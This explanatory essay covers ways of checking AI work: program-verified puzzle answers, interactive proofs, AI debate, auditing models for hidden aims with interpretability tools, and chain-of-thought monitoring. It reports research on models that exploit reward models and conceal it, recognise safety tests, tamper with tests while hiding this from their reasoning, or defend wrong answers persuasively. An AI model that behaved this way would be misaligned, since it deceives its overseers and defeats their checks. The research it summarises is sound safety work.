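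If a model supports its answer with a program, a computer can do some of the checking by running the program. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured what this costs on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. According to ARC Prize, which makes the puzzles, each one typically has three worked examples, and each example shows a grid of coloured squares before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) released the set, it reported that every puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, the same number an AI gets.

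In one puzzle, some of the yellow squares in the grids form plus signs. The unstated rule is to turn every yellow plus sign light blue. A model can produce the new grid directly, but that leaves nothing to check the grid against.

Alternatively, the model can write a program. For example, the program might find every yellow square with a yellow square above it, below it and on either side, and recolour all five. A computer can run this program on the first grid of each worked example and compare the result with the second. The program the researchers obtained for this puzzle reproduced all three worked examples and gave the right answer for the new grid.

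Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues gave 120 puzzles to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model. The model solved 93 when it answered directly, with twelve tries at each new grid, and 68 with the best method that required programs. It solved 28 puzzles directly that it did not solve with any version of that method, and seven with programs that it did not solve directly.

Part of the loss came from also requiring the model to write its programs with a vocabulary of 91 functions for handling grids, which makes the programs easier for people to audit and for a computer to modify. A computer can check ordinary Python just as well. When the researchers also allowed Python, the number of puzzles that only direct answers solved fell from 28 to 21.

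Programs also took more model runs to produce. When the model answered directly, with one try at each new grid, it scored about 64, including partial credit for puzzles with several new grids, and ran 1.4 times per puzzle on average. The program methods needed about five to ten runs per puzzle to match that score.

### What the programs saved

Being able to check a program means that the search can stop once it has found a good one. Because ARC allows two attempts, the researchers stopped when they had two programs that reproduced every worked example but gave different answers for the new grid. They compared this rule with two others, each with a limit of 16 programs per puzzle:

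| When the model stops | Share of the budget saved | Score out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| After all 16 programs | 0% | 66.3 |
| After two fitting programs with different answers | 38% | 66.3 |
| After the first fitting program | 73% | 56.0 |

Stopping after two fitting programs saved more than a third of the model runs without lowering the score. Using programs still took about ten runs per puzzle, seven times as many as answering directly with one try at each grid, which scored almost as well.

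Another advantage of programs is that a computer can improve them without running the model again. The researchers' search started with two programs the model had written, altered and recombined their parts, and tested thousands of variants on the worked examples. This usually took seconds and raised the score by about nine puzzles. The search solved no puzzles when it started without the model's programs.

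### Passing a check and being right

The researchers found a program that reproduced every worked example for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but programs solved at most 68 puzzles, compared with 93 for direct answers. For at least 38 puzzles, therefore, a program passed the check on the worked examples without solving the puzzle.

For example, suppose two plus signs in the new grid share a square, which never happens in the worked examples. A program that recolours each plus sign as soon as it finds it will turn the shared square light blue. When it reaches the second plus sign, one of the five squares is no longer yellow, so the program leaves the other four yellow. A program that finds all the plus signs before recolouring any will get both right. The two programs give identical results on the worked examples, so the check doesn't reveal which one is right.

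An even worse program could store the three finished grids and print each one when given the matching first grid. It would pass the check without containing any rule.

When the model wrote 16 programs per puzzle, at least one program fitted the worked examples in 102 to 106 puzzles, depending on the run. But only 71 or 72 puzzles had a fitting program that was also right about the new grid, so in about 30 puzzles every program that fitted the examples was wrong. In about ten more, the model had written a correct program, but the researchers' selection rule submitted others. Extending the search solved no more puzzles. A separate model trained to choose between programs helped when they came straight from Gemini, but not when they came from the search, which tends to produce similar programs.

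Failing the check was much more informative than passing it, because programs that failed on a worked example almost never gave the right answer for the new grid. The check was therefore nearly complete (it rejected hardly any right programs) but far from sound (it accepted many wrong ones).

Lean's check of the Riemann proof was much stronger than the worked examples because it covered the statement that mathematicians wanted to establish. The worked examples only show that a program reproduces three known grids, not that it will work on a fourth. The same problem affects much practical advice. Suppose an AI advises a hospital to open 40 more beds and supplies a program that reproduces the demand for beds in each of the past three winters. A program that just listed the three past figures would reproduce them too, so the match doesn't show that the program can predict next winter's demand.

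Passing a check means more when it covers more cases, especially if the developers keep some of them out of the search. In a second experiment, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues searched for programs that correct errors in a simulated quantum computer, then tested the finished programs on 200,000 simulated runs that the search had never used. One program failed on 3.17 per cent of them. The most accurate published method failed on 2.82 per cent but took more than seven times as long. With so many new cases, luck or memorisation can't explain the result. It still applies only to the kind of noise in the simulation, and a real machine may behave differently.

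Readable programs also let a reader find the cause of a failure, which the error rate alone would not reveal. When the researchers rewrote a published method in their own vocabulary, they noticed a setting that the standard software doesn't let users change. A fast version of the method failed on about 48 per cent of runs without this setting and on about 5 per cent with it.

### Will better models make checking cheaper?

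In both experiments, a model lost accuracy when it had to find an answer and support it in a prescribed form at the same time. The translator separates these tasks. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest, but haven't tried, a similar approach for puzzles. The model would answer first and then write a program that reproduces both the worked examples and its own answer. Having to match a correct answer would rule out programs such as the one that misses overlapping plus signs, but the model may well find a program that fits its answer even when that answer is wrong.

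The puzzle results so far suggest that requiring checkable programs lowers scores more as models improve, even though the models also get better at writing programs. With one try per grid, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 64 by answering directly, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95. With eight programs per puzzle in the restricted vocabulary, the score rose only from 63 to 67. The newer model may have seen some of the puzzles in training, since they are public, and this would probably help most with direct answers.

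Written explanations have a similar problem. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models' explanations helped other AI models judge whether an answer was right. The most accurate models' explanations tended to help least, mainly because they made wrong answers harder to catch. This may be partly because stronger models' mistakes tend to be on harder questions, although the measure partly adjusts for difficulty.

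A separate comparison suggests that a common training method, which rewards a model for responses people prefer, can make wrong answers harder to catch. Before one small model had this training, its explanations helped the judges catch 72 per cent of the wrong answers to school maths problems that they had accepted when they saw only the answer. After the training, the explanations helped them catch 60 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made wrong explanations more fluent.

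Adding information to explanations helped, but rewriting them in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help. For maths problems, the useful information was where a solution disagreed with other attempts at the same problem. For factual questions, it was which claims a stronger model had found to be false.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 models and more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning, the reasoning of more accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but the third most accurate ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and legible. The study measured whether weak models could finish a solution rather than whether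 they could check it, though Roytburg and colleagues found that the two were related in maths and logic.

For any particular task, the accuracy lost by making answers checkable will probably shrink eventually as models improve. Current models are so good at grade-school maths that they should be able to write legible solutions and still get nearly everything right. But people will give better models harder tasks, where the loss may be as large as before. Developers who reward models only for correct or popular answers have little reason to expect those answers to be checkable.

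*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) suggests training models to state intermediate claims that a program can test with little compute, even when the models don't need those claims to reach the answer. In the library problem, the model would have to write 42 + 126 = 168, the step that Kim and Lee's translator left out.

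## Checking an AI's argument by asking it questions

Even a clear solution from an AI can be too long for its reader to check in full. The reader can instead question the AI about parts she chooses and check its replies. Such exchanges between a prover and a verifier are called interactive proofs, and computer scientists have studied them since the 1980s. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, because she asks questions the prover can't predict.

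Suppose a woman says that tea tastes different if the milk goes into the cup first. Her host can't taste any difference. Out of her sight, he tosses a coin to decide how to pour each cup, and she tastes it and names the order. If the two kinds taste the same, she can only guess, and her chance of getting five cups right is 1 in 32. If she gets all five right, the host has good reason to believe her, though he still doesn't know how she does it.

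In theory, this kind of questioning can settle extremely hard problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) discusses a theorem showing that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long solving it would take. One such problem is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, even on a huge board. But the theorem assumes that the problem is precisely defined and that the verifier never makes a mistake.

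### A protocol for a reader who makes mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) adapt interactive proofs to a person who has limited time and sometimes gets a check wrong. They aim for what they call verifiability without transparency, where the person decides whether to accept a claim by checking things relevant to it, without seeing inside the AI or learning how it reached its answer.

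In their main example, an AI proposes a conference timetable and claims that it has no conflicts. The review goes as follows:

1. The organiser fixes the timetable, the records to check it against and the full list of requirements. She also decides how many questions she has time for and what risk of accepting a faulty timetable she can tolerate, say 5 per cent.
2. She draws a requirement at random, such as that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, and asks the AI for the relevant entries.
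3. She compares the entries with her records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, she rejects the timetable.
4. If the check passes, it counts as evidence and she draws again. She accepts the timetable once the evidence reaches a threshold that she fixed in advance, and rejects it if she runs out of time first.

She may also ask the AI to explain something, but its explanations don't count as evidence. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that supports this rule. People who could question an AI system about its explanations understood it better and trusted it more than people who saw the explanations on a dashboard, but both groups clearly relied on it too much.

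### The two theorems

The guarantees depend on three numbers:

- $q$ is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly.
- $c$ is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly.
- $a$ is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer.

If every mistake by the person lets a false claim pass, its chance of passing one check is at most

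$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q).$$

The evidence $M$ starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$. The person accepts the claim when $M$ reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk she chose. For a risk of 5 per cent, the threshold is 20.

The first theorem concerns soundness. If the claim is false, then however the AI answers,

$$\Pr(M \text{ ever reaches } 1/\delta) \le \delta.$$

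It works like a series of bets in which the organiser starts with £1 and stakes all her money on each check. A pass multiplies her money by $1/\bar{q}$, but the chance of a pass is at most $\bar{q}$, so on average she never gains. Her chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, no matter when she decides to stop.

The second theorem concerns completeness. If the claim is true, the AI is honest and $K$ passed checks are enough to reach the threshold in time, then

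$$\Pr(\text{accept}) \ge \prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m,$$

where $a_m$ and $c_m$ are the values for check number $m$. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

Anyone who applies the theorems has to justify these numbers. The value of $q$ can come from the structure of the task, such as random draws from a complete list. The value of $c$ is harder to establish, because it must hold even if the AI gives accurate answers in a confusing form. An average success rate across many people is not enough. The value of $a$ matters only for the second theorem, so a dishonest AI can't weaken the first.

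The claim must also be definitely true or false, and it must stay the same throughout the review. If the AI revises the timetable after a rejection, the organiser has to start the review again, and the theorems don't limit the risk over repeated attempts. If 20 faulty timetables in a row each had a 5 per cent chance of getting through, she would have a 64 per cent chance of accepting one of them.

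### A check that catches any error half the time

Suppose a bakery supplies 20 shops with 20 products made from 20 ingredients. An AI works out how much of each ingredient every shop's order requires, 400 figures in all. The manager would need 8,000 multiplications to calculate them all herself. Instead, she can toss a coin for each shop and combine the orders of the shops that come up heads. Calculating the ingredients for the combined order takes 400 multiplications. She then adds up the AI's figures for the same shops and compares the totals with her own.

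If even one figure is wrong, the totals disagree at least half the time. Suppose the AI got the flour for the Leeds shop wrong. However the coins for the other 19 shops land, the flour totals can match with Leeds included or with Leeds left out, but not both. This is a version of Freivalds' check, a 1977 method that Zhang and colleagues use as an example.

A table with an error therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance, or 3.1 per cent, of passing five such checks. That assumes the manager makes no mistakes. If she carries out 99 per cent of the checks correctly and the AI always answers adequately, then

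$$\bar{q} = 1 - 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505, \qquad \bar{q}^{\,5} \approx 3.3\%, \qquad 0.99^5 \approx 95\%.$$

Four passed checks bring the evidence to about 15, and a fifth brings it to about 30, past the threshold of 20. With five checks, she accepts a correct table about 95 per cent of the time. She could do up to ten and still accept at least 90 per cent of correct tables.

Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with a single attempt at the whole multiplication, with the same total effort for each. They calculate that the risk of accepting a wrong result is at most 3.3 per cent with the five checks and 6.2 per cent with the single attempt. But these figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. When they halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, its limit fell to 3.4 per cent, so the example shows only that splitting up a check can help.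 It also provides little evidence about conversation, since the manager could check the finished table without asking the AI anything.

### Twenty requirements and one conflict

Random checks work much worse for the timetable. Suppose it has 20 requirements and violates one of them. A random draw finds the conflict only one time in twenty, so a faulty timetable passes each check with a probability of 95 per cent. An organiser who never makes mistakes and draws from the full list each time needs 59 checks to bring the risk below 5 per cent, because

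$$0.95^{58} \approx 5.1\%, \qquad 0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%.$$

An organiser who is right 99 per cent of the time needs 60, and would then accept a conflict-free timetable only about 55 per cent of the time.

She would do better to check each of the 20 requirements once. She would then miss a single conflict at most 1 per cent of the time and accept a correct timetable about 82 per cent of the time. Skipping requirements she has already drawn barely helps, because she would still have to check 19 of the 20 to bring the risk down to 5 per cent.

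Longer lists need even more checks. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90 per cent of the time, reaching the threshold takes 332 passed checks. If she draws at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up on whatever looks suspicious in the conversation, it takes 1,663. Her follow-up questions may well find a conflict sooner, but nobody can say in advance how likely that is, so they don't count towards the threshold.

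Spot checks work best when a false claim would fail many of the possible checks. Suppose an AI has labelled a million photographs and its client can tolerate a few mistakes. If at least a tenth of the labels were wrong, 29 random checks would have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, and the same number would be enough for ten million photographs. But 29 checks provide almost no evidence that every label is right. Spot checks are also likely to miss a single disastrous clause in a contract or a single security hole in a program.

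The bakery's claim was also that every figure was right, yet a few checks were enough, because each one combined the figures from about half the shops and any wrong figure could change the total. Interactive proofs get much of their power from rewriting a claim so that a single error shows up in many places. This is possible for arithmetic, but nobody knows how to do it for most contracts or medical advice.

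Chen and colleagues reach a similar condition for tasks that depend on human judgement, such as deciding whether every passage of a long contract is acceptable. They prove that one AI can convince a verifier who obtains only a few of the judgements if the task is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements would not change the result. They note that no such method can work for every task, because some results depend on each judgement being right. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority view of several people. This would guard against careless judgements, but one disastrous clause would still be enough to make a contract unacceptable, so the result could still depend on a single judgement.

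### Simulations in which an AI asks the questions

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, most of them from Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*. One language model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model, usually weaker, then accepted the argument, rejected it or challenged its weakest claim. The exchange lasted up to 12 turns.

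The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from which the researchers used 513 questions. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer:

| Questions | Answering and checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
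| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, the Claude and GPT checkers were useful filters. Gemini gave too few wrong answers to tell. On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

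In two further tests, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers in the first test. In the second, Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could easily be chance.

The theorems don't cover these simulations, because the checking model chose its own challenges and could accept an answer without asking anything. No people took part either. The theorems assume that people can carry out such checks reliably, but how reliably they can do so is still unknown.

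### One persuasive AI or two opponents

A second AI could make the timetable much easier to review. If its task is to prove the first AI wrong, it can search the whole list and point to the conflict, so the organiser has to check only that requirement. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this approach, known as debate, in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. In theory, debate works even for tasks that are not robust, but Chen and colleagues object that it assumes two equally capable AIs, one of which argues for the truth.

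Experiments often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer and may take questions from the judge. In many of them, the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with stronger advisers more often whether the answer they defended was right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, and fewer switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

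The newest experiment with people is less clear-cut. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in several formats on little-known facts about technologies such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41 to 58 per cent, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (51 per cent before and 49 after).

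The group that saw debates started ten points lower than the group that had an adviser and finished only nine points higher. The experiment therefore supports the claim that debate corrects mistakes more strongly than the claim that it leaves people much better informed than an adviser would. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy to 65 per cent. Letting them discuss the debate with one another did not raise it further.

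AI judges benefited less reliably. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

An adviser who is wrong half the time is more misleading than a typical chatbot. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided this problem by having an AI defend the answer it had actually given to a programming problem or visual puzzle. The defence still made AI judges more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique gave nearly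 all the benefit, so a long debate may be unnecessary. Debate may also be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that it made models less likely to exploit their judge's weaknesses.

People can fall for rhetoric even when an opponent has the chance to answer it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, logical fallacies or sheer length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a random selection of tricks might have less effect.

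Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People found the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Of the people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. This fits the rule in Zhang and colleagues' protocol that only passed checks count, however well the AI argues, but it doesn't prove that telling judges to look at the evidence would help.

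### Is checking really easier than producing?

All these methods assume that a person can check work she couldn't have produced. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that checking work is not, in general, easier than producing it. A programmer can easily write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks people believe checking is easier because they are thinking of the problems computer scientists call NP, which are by definition those whose solutions are easy to check when the answer is yes.

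One reply is that the buyer of a program can reject any that doesn't obviously stop, and can ask for a simpler one or for a proof that it stops. The producer can also make checking easier by supplying extra information. For example, it can be very hard to confirm that a large number is the product of exactly two primes, but much easier if the producer supplies the primes.

Wentworth answers that checking becomes hard when the producer may be trying to deceive. A program that seems certain to stop could still contain a trick. He thinks reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty.

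His critics respond that another AI could look for the trick, and that a person can usually confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out. For example, a sceptic can test a claimed security hole by attacking the program. One critic looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly easily once they knew where to look. Wentworth considers this weak evidence, because people would mostly miss the tricks that are too hard to recognise. He adds that juries are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers point out the flaws in each other's cases, but juries can also go wrong for other reasons.

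Both sides have a point, because confirming a flaw can take much less work than confirming that there are none. The organiser needs only a minute to see that Lee's two sessions overlap, but she may have to check all 20 requirements to be sure that there are no conflicts. If a debate opponent finds no conflict, she still can't be sure, because it may have missed one. Chen and colleagues also mention that a dishonest AI may construct an argument whose flaw is very hard for its opponent to find, which is a known weakness of debate.

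People often make checking easier by restricting what the producer may deliver. It is hard to tell whether arbitrary web code is harmless, so many websites let users post only in a simple formatting language that can make text bold or add a link but can't do much damage. The restriction also rules out many harmless pages, just as requiring a model to write checkable solutions can lead it to get fewer answers right.

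## What a model's reasoning and internals reveal that its answers do not

Checking an answer shows whether it is right, but not how the system would handle a question that nobody checks. Suppose a wholesaler trains an AI to choose suppliers and rewards it whenever the purchasing manager approves its choice. The training could produce a system that looks for the best deal, or one that looks for whatever the manager will approve. Both recommend the same supplier as long as the manager can judge the offers. If an offer contains a costly clause that she would overlook, only the system that looks for the best deal has a reason to avoid it. If she could judge every offer, even a thousand good recommendations wouldn't show the wholesaler which system it has.

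AI researchers describe this as a difference in aims, or objectives. A system has an aim in this sense if it tends to choose whatever brings about a certain result, even in situations its training did not cover. Having an aim needn't imply feelings or consciousness.

A system's aims don't matter if a check catches everything that could go wrong. Nobody had to ask about Claude's aims when it wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean rejects false proofs regardless of their source. Random spot checks can also be enough if the system can't tell which answers people will check and later cases resemble the ones they checked. Both kinds of check get harder as AI takes on larger tasks. OpenAI considers it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

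### A model with a hidden aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a wrong aim deliberately put into a model. They gave the model to four teams of researchers who knew neither the aim nor how the model had acquired it.

The aim was to exploit reward models. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot can earn high scores for answers that people don't want. The training had two stages, according to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*:

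1. The model learned from text that included invented documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Anyone who asked this model for an omelette recipe might notice the chocolate, but it would just seem odd unless they knew the model's aim in adding it. An auditor who knew that aim could also predict what the model would do elsewhere, and would test its medical advice, where the same aim could hurt someone.

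Three of the four teams found the aim. They could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that inspecting active features inside the model helped identify the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

Asking a model about its aims is unreliable even if nobody has trained it to conceal them. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested an ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and similar matters. The model answered four of them with false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective.

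### How researchers find features

At each step of its computation, a language model holds long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely means much, because the model represents more concepts than a list has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns, called features, in a large dictionary. If a list had only three numbers, (2, 3, 2), and the dictionary contained (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), the autoencoder could describe the list as 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0). A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it with what they have in common, such as "Texas".

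A feature labeled "Texas" could be responding to something else that tends to occur in texts about Texas. Researchers can test the label by changing the feature and watching the model's answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes such a test with features from a related tool. When researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a Texas feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

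### Auditing without the training data

AI agents can now carry out such audits too. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent took on the challenge that Anthropic had set the human teams. It used features to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

But the tools in these early audits worked mainly by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the documents that had caused it, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026). The paper reports that AI auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have served largely as a way to search the training data. Such a search would be less useful in practice, because the harmful documents may be very rare,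 or a wrong aim may not come from any particular documents.

Anthropic therefore tried to read the aim directly from the activations. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations into a short English text, and the other tries to rebuild the list from that text. Both learn from how close the rebuilt list comes to the original, using the score

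$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt lists}}{\text{average squared distance of the lists from their mean}}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means the copies do no better than returning the average list every time. The Claude versions scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Without seeing the training data, AI auditors found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with this tool, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. A successful auditor typically asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and then used the tool to read the activations behind the answer. The tool described them with phrases such as "known reward model biases".

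The result depended on where the auditors looked. An autoencoder applied to a later stage of the computation revealed individual preferences but not the aim behind them. Searching the training data could be much easier than examining the model's internals. Auditors who had only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. When they also had the data from later training, they did worse because they mostly searched that data instead.

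### A description that fits but isn't true

The English texts are often partly false. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt about a carrot and a rabbit that did not contain them. A reader can catch this error by looking at the prompt, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* traces the difficulty to the score. A text that lets the second copy rebuild the activations must contain enough information to identify them, but it needn't describe them accurately. Similarly, "the café where the bank used to be" can lead a visitor to the right building even if there was never a bank there.

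Anthropic's researchers therefore treat the texts as leads and look for independent confirmation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The texts referred to Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

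The tool has also raised doubts about safety tests. One test checked whether Claude would delete important files or do similar damage while programming. In 16 per cent of cases, the texts showed signs that the model had recognised the test, though it never wrote this in its reasoning or answers. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

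To check these readings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test questions to look more realistic. Signs that the model recognized a test usually became rarer or stayed the same. This supports the claim that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it could be simpler than recognition of a test, such as a response to artificial wording.

### When questions work better than internals

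Access to a model's internals doesn't always help an auditor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. An AI auditor investigated each model and succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without using internals. The tool used a helper model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue.

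Tools that used internals helped much less. They raised the average success rate from about 40 to 47 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and made almost no difference on models that had learned from sample conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could find good evidence that the auditor then failed to use.

The difference from the 2025 audit is probably due in part to what the auditors had to find. Flattery shows up in a model's answers if someone asks enough questions, whereas the hidden aim in the 2025 audit was a reason behind many unrelated habits. Output checks seem well suited to finding existing bad behaviour, but internals should matter more for explaining it and predicting where else it will occur.

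A weakness of all these experiments is that researchers implanted the behaviour themselves. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that how well a tool could read a model varied greatly with the training method, even when the behaviour was equally strong. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether success with implanted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally.

Tools that perform well in one setting may also have blind spots in another. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer questions about another model's activations. These models beat other interpretability tools at uncovering secrets that researchers had trained models to keep. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training such a tool on the activations of a secret-keeping model can leave it unable to detect the concepts it should reveal.

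### Reasoning in plain words

Many models also produce a chain of thought, which people can read without translating activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several companies and institutes, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for safety. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the reasoning and flag suspicious parts for people to review.

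Their argument starts from how most language models compute. For each word or part of a word, the model passes information through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down as text and then reads it. A long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, much as a person multiplying two large numbers has to write down the intermediate results. Models could in principle give words private meanings, but they learn from human writing and mostly use words as people do.

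Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. When they exploit a flaw in a test, for instance, their chain of thought often contains explicit phrases such as "Let's hack". One explanation is that developers usually reward only the final result. Training discourages answers that look bad but puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look good.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's chain of thought fragile because several changes could end it. Much longer training on final results might make the reasoning drift away from readable English. New designs might let models do more of their reasoning in activations instead of text. Developers could also destroy the chain of thought's value as evidence by rewarding models for reasoning that looks acceptable.

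### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Suppose a model earns one point whenever a program it was asked to repair passes a set of tests. It can repair the program properly, which works 40 per cent of the time, or tamper with the tests, which always works. At first, its chain of thought mentions any tampering. The developers then deduct a point whenever the chain of thought mentions tampering.

| What the model does | What the reasoning mentions | Average reward |
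|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program properly | The repair | 0.4 |
| Tampers with the tests | The tampering | 0 |
| Tampers with the tests | Nothing suspicious | 1 |

The developers wanted to discourage tampering, but the score deduction applies only to mentioning it. Since training makes higher-scoring patterns more likely, it may produce a model that tampers as often as before but no longer mentions it, so the reasoning would look better while revealing less.

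Training can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may make its reasoning more pleasant too. OpenAI once unintentionally graded the chain of thought while training some of its models and then investigated the effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that the investigation removed about 80 per cent of the worry that the accident had added about deploying these models. The reviewer still saw a small chance, perhaps 3 per cent, that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking aims or other worrying things, which would have deprived researchers of evidence they needed.

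Some training on the reasoning may avoid this effect. Like training for legible solutions, it can reward a text for what a reader can learn from it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicit training for monitorability (how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing) improved it in several settings, and links these gains to greater faithfulness. It is still unknown whether the gains persist after further training or when a model adapts to avoid detection.

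### Does the reasoning match the computation?

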